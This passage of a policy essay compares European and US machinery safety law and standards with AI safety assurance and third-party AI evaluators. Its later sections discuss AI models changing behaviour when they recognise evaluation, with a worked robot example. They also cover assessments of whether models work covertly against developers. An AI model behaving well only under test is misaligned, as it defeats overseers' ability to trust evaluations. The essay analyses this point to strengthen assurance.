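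The French occupational risk body EUROGIP explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that the result depends on what the delegated acts contain. This seems right, since the acts could keep a requirement to test a person-detecting camera under realistic conditions or reduce it to a general instruction to consider accuracy.

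At the Commission's meeting in April 2026, the trade unions' research institute, ETUI, raised a problem with the rules on seat belts for mobile machinery. The Commission had meant to make belts compulsory, but the final Regulation appears to allow alternatives such as a padded interior. Existing harmonised standards do require belts, so the Commission advised manufacturers to follow those standards for now. National representatives pointed out that a court would follow the text of the law. A voluntary standard can thus be stricter than the law it supports, but manufacturers can then choose to meet only the law's weaker requirement.

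### The United States relies more on employers

US law has no equivalent of the CE marking for machinery. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 puts duties on employers, and OSHA enforces them. OSHA has no standard specifically for industrial robots, so it applies general rules, such as those on machine guarding and on shutting off power before maintenance.

Where no specific rule fits, OSHA can use the *general duty clause*, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation, OSHA has to show, among other things, that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it.

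*Consensus standards*, which industry committees write and companies follow voluntarily, can help to prove that an industry knew of a danger and how to prevent it. The one for robots is R15.06, from the Association for Advancing Automation. Its 2012 edition adopted the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, and its 2025 edition adopted ISO's 2025 edition. If a robot crushes a worker in a cell with no interlock on the gate, OSHA can use R15.06 as evidence of both points. Injured workers can use the standard in a similar way when they sue a manufacturer.

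The same technical text has different legal effects in Europe and the United States. In Europe, following ISO 10218 helps a manufacturer show that a robot cell is legal before anyone uses it. In the United States, departing from R15.06 may count against a company after an inspection or accident. The American approach lets new technology reach factories sooner, but it depends on people recognising the hazard, and an injury might be the first clear evidence of a neural network's unusual errors.

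OSHA can also make a consensus standard binding by writing it into a regulation. It did this with many standards in the early 1970s, and some of those rules are still in force, although the committees have since revised the original standards several times. A binding standard is easier to enforce, but changing it takes a new rulemaking.

Compulsory third-party assessment can also block a technology if no assessor comes forward, as happened with an American rule for mechanical presses. In 1988, OSHA allowed light curtains to start a press automatically once the operator's hands were clear, provided that an OSHA-recognised organisation validated the system. When OSHA reviewed the rule in 2004, no organisation had taken on the role, so factories could not legally use light curtains this way. Europe already has notified bodies for machinery, but few have much experience with neural networks.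 A similar shortage of assessors could keep a useful person-detecting camera off the market, or push assessors to approve systems they don't fully understand.

### Are the standards too slow?

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists delays in setting standards among the EU's "Terrible Ten" barriers to the single market. In October 2026, the Commission proposed a new law on standardisation. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the proposal is meant to cut the average development time from six years to four. The law would set clearer deadlines and let companies use interim documents to support conformity while a full standard is still in progress.

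A standard that took four years from October 2026 would arrive more than two years after the deadline for the delegated acts. A supplier that retrained its network every four weeks would release 52 versions during those four years. Standards that prescribe a particular kind of network or test dataset would therefore become outdated quickly. A requirement to show how often a system fails to detect people, under stated conditions, could remain useful for much longer.

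BusinessEurope (2026), an employers' federation, also wants faster work, but argues that the system depends on consensus and technical excellence. Consensus has practical value because manufacturers are more likely to follow a rule they helped write, and people familiar with a machine can raise objections that expose mistakes. But these benefits alone do not easily justify the 14 years between editions of ISO 10218, and quicker drafting would not have prevented the 19-month wait for a citation.

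The Commission can also write its own technical rules, called *common specifications*, which give the same presumption as a harmonised standard. The October proposal describes them as a targeted fallback. An earlier proposal sought to extend them to sixteen more laws. *Common Specifications*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), objects that the conditions in that proposal were vague and that the Commission might use common specifications as a substitute for standards. For AI in machinery, a temporary specification could be better than each notified body inventing its own criteria, as long as machine builders and safety experts can comment on it first.

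### Who can read the rules?

Companies usually have to buy ISO standards, and the designer of a single robot cell may need a dozen. The cost makes it harder for a small firm to comply, and for a worker or researcher to check whether, say, a limit on contact force is reasonable.

An Irish group and Public.Resource.Org, the American campaigner Carl Malamud's organisation, asked the Commission for free access to harmonised standards on toys. The EU's Court of Justice decided in their favour in March 2024, in the Malamud ruling. *Is it really all about the money* explains that the court held that such standards form part of EU law and should be available free of charge.

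The ruling left open whether the Commission had to publish the standards in full or only release them on request, and whether copyright still applied (Verfassungsblog, 2024). Euronews (2024) reported that the applicants' lawyers expected a "full reset" of European standardisation, while CEN and CENELEC insisted that their copyright was unaffected.

ISO and the IEC sued the Commission in December 2024. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025) records their complaint that the Commission neither consulted them about disclosure nor considered international standards separately from harmonised ones. Kommerskollegium notes that from March 2024, while the dispute continued, no harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC texts went forward for citation. Because of the ruling on free access, IBF Solutions had doubted that ISO 10218 would be cited. The ruling thus helped to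 delay legal recognition of this safety standard, although the Commission eventually cited it.

Under a second judgment, in April 2026, people affected by an EU law must have free access to certain standards built into it, even if intellectual property rights protect those standards (Clarke-Williams, 2026). CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and stressed that it did not affect copyright. The Commission's October proposal would create repositories where anyone could read standards developed under EU law.

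The main argument for charging for standards is that sales fund their development. Without that income, governments or the participating companies would have to pay more, and the companies might expect more influence in return. But the loss may be manageable, because only 3,614 of 24,982 European standards (about 14%) are harmonised, according to KAN's *The end of the “paywall” for standards?*. The German standards body, DIN, offers 446 of them free and has not yet seen a financial loss, partly because it interprets the ruling narrowly. The financial effect could grow if all harmonised standards became free, especially if they sell better than the rest.

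Making a standard free to read seems well worth this cost when the standard largely determines whether a machine is legal. It would also help with AI, since neural network researchers often work in fields far from machinery safety and are unlikely to buy its standards out of curiosity.

### Who writes the rules?

Manufacturers have the staff, money and commercial reasons to attend committee meetings for years, but the workers who clear jams from machines rarely have these. If the two sides disagree about whether a costly guard is practicable, the manufacturers who would pay for it may outnumber the workers on the committee.

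KAN (2025) wants people affected by a standard to be able to take part free of charge. It also supports a guaranteed minimum level of participation and stronger voting rights for groups that represent society. The Commission's October proposal would strengthen the duty of standards bodies to include small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, still objects that the proposal could reduce small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation (EUbusiness, *New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026).

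A complaint to the European Ombudsman raised concerns about the transparency of the process and the range of experts in JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act. The committee's membership matters to factory workers because machine builders may soon rely on its standards, and few experts have both investigated press accidents and trained neural networks.

Including manufacturers on the committees is justified because they know how their machines work and what a requirement would cost. Without them, a committee might require a guard that makes cleaning impossible, which workers would then bypass. Public authorities can also check the committees' work. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard or cite it with restrictions, as it did with one for garden shredders, and EU countries can file formal objections.

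France has used this power against a 2013 standard for ride-on lawnmowers. It presented data on rollover accidents, and other countries supported stricter requirements. In April 2026, when the standard was 13 years old, the expert group discussed the objection and put it on the agenda for its next meeting. If challenging a standard takes this long and requires accident data, a weak standard for learned protective functions could remain in use for a long time, because the errors it permits may be rare and hard to trace.

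## Where does the comparison between machines and AI systems fail?

When no harmonised standard covers a person-detecting camera, the notified body assessing it has to decide which parts of machinery practice still apply. Researchers disagree about which parts apply to AI in general, including models that do not control machinery.

### The case for borrowing from safety engineering

Engineers in fields such as aviation have dealt with software-related accidents for decades. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI researchers and policymakers have yet to learn from this experience. He builds on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of *system safety*, which treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations.

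One of her lessons is that reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives the example of AI weather forecasts in aviation. A forecast can be wrong without endangering a flight, because real-time measurements correct it and pilots train for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that nobody can call an AI model safe in isolation.

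Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, also wants AI developers to use hazard analysis, but warns against choosing the wrong tools, such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers ask how each part of a system might fail. FMEA suits hardware, whose random failures engineers can measure, but a model's failures are systematic. Careful development is also weaker evidence of safety for a model than for ordinary software, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

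Khlaaf also separates safety from *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems follow human values and goals. For example, a robot can do what its owner intended and still injure a bystander.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University blames many robotaxi problems on teams that were weak in one of four areas, which the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo (2026) lists as safety engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and human-computer interaction. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which he wrote with William Widen, defines acceptable safety as meeting every safety constraint, not just having a low total risk. For example, a constraint could rule out a robotaxi fleet that might halve injuries overall but hit more people in wheelchairs. ISO 12100 is somewhat similar, because a designer can't make up for an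 unguarded blade by slowing down a different part of the machine.

Some recent work uses machinery standards directly. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) takes the chain of hazard, hazardous situation and harm from ISO 12100 and applies it to robots controlled by a language model, adding psychological, operational and consequential hazards to the physical ones. *ARC-2* (2026), which is about keeping a changing system compliant, cites ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) covers the most capable AI models and gives priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, the general guide to writing safety into standards.

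*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines the safety cases that researchers have proposed for advanced AI. Supporters cite the success of safety cases in fields such as nuclear power, where the United Kingdom introduced them in 1965. That success does not support many AI safety cases, because they use a different method, concentrating on whether a finished model passes its tests before release. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout their development, and tests such as the one for bird strikes are only one part of the argument for their safety.

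The machinery standards rest on five assumptions that AI can break.

### Can designers bound the intended use?

A risk assessment starts by defining the machine's limits. If a kitchen robot only loads dishwashers, the designer can work out what it will handle and who will stand near it. If it accepts any spoken instruction, someone may ask it to do a task the designer didn't consider, such as deep-frying chips or holding a ladder.

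Khlaaf argues that general models have so many applications that assessing their risks without stated operating conditions is intractable. Aviation authorities, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. Dobbe goes further than Khlaaf and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He suggests simpler models for many safety-critical uses.

The best reply is that robot standards already deal with a general-purpose component. A robot arm can weld, pack or polish, and ISO treats it as an incomplete machine until an integrator gives it a task. Companies could treat a general model the same way and assess each application separately.

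This works well in a warehouse, where the integrator controls the tasks. At home, the owner is in effect the integrator and is unlikely to do a risk assessment. Koopman (2025) considers a safety case for an autonomous system incomplete if it leaves out who prevents misuse and who deals with departures from the system's operating environment. The manufacturer could train the robot to refuse unsuitable tasks, but that refusal would be a learned protective function that needs its own evidence.

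### Can designers list the hazards in advance?

A robot with 200 household objects within reach can combine them in 19,900 pairs. Nearly all are harmless, but mixing bleach with an acidic cleaner is dangerous. Testing every pair would still not cover the order of actions, the temperature of a pan or whether a child is in the room. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) describes how the number of scenarios grows exponentially while the dangerous ones are rare.

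Designers can instead start with the outcomes to prevent and look for commands that could cause them, as in Leveson's *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA). The designer of the household robot doesn't have to list every pair of cleaning products if the robot is forbidden to pour one into a container that has held another. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends the method for advanced AI because it includes human and organisational causes that FMEA can miss.

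However, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that STPA cannot guarantee that every hazard is found either. Someone has to know that the mixture is dangerous, and the robot has to recognise bleach in an unlabelled bottle. Machinery designers can miss hazards too, but a committee on press brakes can draw on decades of accident records, while the makers of a household robot have hardly any.

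### Does the product stay as the assessor found it?

Updates can change a network's performance, but it can also change when nobody has updated the network. If a factory gives its workers reflective winter coats unlike anything in the training images, an interlocked gate will still work as before, but a person-detecting network's miss rate may no longer match the one in its assessment.

One response is to monitor whether operating conditions still match the training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) simulates a convoy of automated vehicles that recognise traffic signs. It combines SafeML, a technique for detecting differences between training and operating data, with a probabilistic model of how failures lead to accidents. This updates the estimated risk during operation, so the vehicles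 can adapt. A robot cell could similarly slow its arm when its camera images differ from the training data.

Monitoring works better for a lasting change than for a single unusual event. If every worker wears the new coat, the statistics will change within one or two work shifts, but if one visitor wears it for five minutes, the network may fail to detect the visitor before the monitor has enough data to react.

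### Do separate parts fail independently?

A network can share a weakness with another network or with its backup. In a *Simplex* architecture, a simple safety layer protects people from the errors of a complex controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) lets the safety layer use some machine-learning outputs. The paper proves that the original safety guarantee still holds if those outputs come from functions independent of the one the layer guards against.

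For example, a delivery vehicle's safety layer might check one network's obstacle detection and use a second network's estimate of the vehicle's position. If both networks rely on the same camera, glare could cause errors in both, and the proof would no longer apply.

A whole fleet can also fail at once. Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a 1% chance of an accident in a year. If the accidents come from wear, the manufacturer can expect about ten every year and can learn from the first. Now suppose they come from a faulty update that has a 1% chance of occurring each year and makes every robot injure someone. The average is still ten accidents a year, but 99 years out of 100 pass without any, and the remaining year has 1,000.

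A performance level does not distinguish these cases, because it describes the average failure rate of one safety function. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) distinguishes *individual risk*, the yearly probability that a particular person dies, from *societal risk*, the probability of an event with many deaths. Machinery standards can mostly ignore societal risk, because a press injures only people close to it.

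A manufacturer can reduce the danger by installing an update on ten robots first and keeping a separate speed limiter on all of them. But a trial in July would not reveal a fault that occurs only in snow.

### Does the item behave the same during a test?

A contactor on a test bench wears out in the same way as one in a factory. Machines have changed their behaviour during tests before, but only because people programmed them to. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for instance, had software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during the tests.

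An AI model may react to being evaluated or overseen, even if nobody intended it to. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research reports that its work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

A household robot could recognise a test because a mannequin has been used in place of a baby. Suppose the robot refuses every hazardous instruction when it recognises a test, but otherwise carries out one in 100. That failure rate is too high for level d, and if the robot recognised none of the tests, the 3,000 trials from the earlier example should produce about 30 failures. If it recognised 99% of them, the expected number would fall to 0.3, and the robot would have about a 74% chance of passing without a failure. Making the tests more realistic would help far more than doubling their number.

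The best response is protection that does not depend on the model's behaviour, such as a separate speed limiter. For harm that such protection can't prevent, assessors can also study ordinary use and the model's training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives models' awareness of being evaluated as one of three reasons why testing only the final version is not enough.

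The problem is less serious for simpler systems. A small network that only detects people has no obvious way to recognize a test and change its behavior, though it may still detect a dummy more easily than a real person.

### When every part works as specified

In May 2016, a Tesla driving on Autopilot near Williston, Florida, hit a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. As Dobbe recounts, US investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a lorry crossing its path. The design also let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. More reliable parts would not have solved either problem.

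Leveson argues that accidents often arise from interactions between parts that may each work as specified. She treats safety as a control problem. A controller needs a goal, a way to act, feedback and a model of the process it controls, and accidents often happen when that model does not match reality.

The conveyor that crushed a technician's hand in an earlier example fits this description well, because its program did not account for a person removing the casting. An engineer using STPA would ask when the command to start the pusher is dangerous, and would conclude that the pusher must not start while anyone can reach the pick-up point.

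The objection applies most strongly to the reliability calculation in ISO 13849-1. An interlock on the robot's gate rated at performance level e would not have prevented the conveyor accident, because the interlock did not stop the pusher. The objection applies less to ISO 12100, because designers start from hazards and have to consider foreseeable misuse. ISO 11161 deals specifically with interactions between machines.

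These standards offer less guidance on staffing, production targets and managers who tolerate a taped-over safety switch. Dobbe argues that product safety standards concentrate on technical measures and can never be sufficient on their own. The German surveys of defeated safeguards, which also implicated managers, support his argument.

STPA does not replace the reliability calculation. Once the engineer has decided that an open gate must stop the pusher, someone still has to determine how often the interlock may fail. Leveson doubts that probabilities are always the best way to understand risk. She may be right about neural networks, but probabilities work reasonably well for a contactor with a known rate of wear.

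### Machine certificates and AI developers' outside assessors

AI developers expanded their own forms of assurance in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations' assessments complement OpenAI's safety cases, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

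| | Machine that needs a notified body | AI model under the 2026 arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criterion? | EU law, with details from standards committees | Mainly the developer, though assessors choose some of the questions |
| Who may refuse? | The notified body can refuse a certificate, and authorities can withdraw the product | The developer decides, and assessors can only report |
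| What do outsiders see? | Usually a declaration or certificate, but not the risk assessment | Assessors' reports, possibly with redactions |

Third-party assessments of robots and AI systems involve some similar work. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes two typical phases in a robot's assessment: a review of design documents or source code, and tests of the robot. Apollo Research will likewise study training data and monitoring records and run tests. It has six people and four months to assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers and that models have not attempted this during internal use.

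Khlaaf and Myers West object to developers choosing their own criteria. They argue that a safety case should show that a system meets a threshold set by society through democratic debate. They cite the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people a year. Machinery only partly meets this requirement, because manufacturers influence the committees that write its standards.

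AI assessors may publish more than machinery assessors usually do. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require certain redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can then explain how the omission affects its conclusions. By comparison, the announcement of the certified NeuraSafe camera did not give a miss rate.

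Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but thinks they give less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. The lack of a power to refuse is probably the larger weakness. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if their findings barely influence developers' decisions.

A power to refuse would also require enough qualified assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) acknowledges the shortage of assessors but cites the growth of product testing laboratories as evidence that demand can create more. The American rule on light curtains for presses is a counterexample, because no organisation took on the role of assessor in 16 years. AI developers have found several willing assessors, but a six-week pilot such as Transluce's requires much less capacity than approving every new model would.
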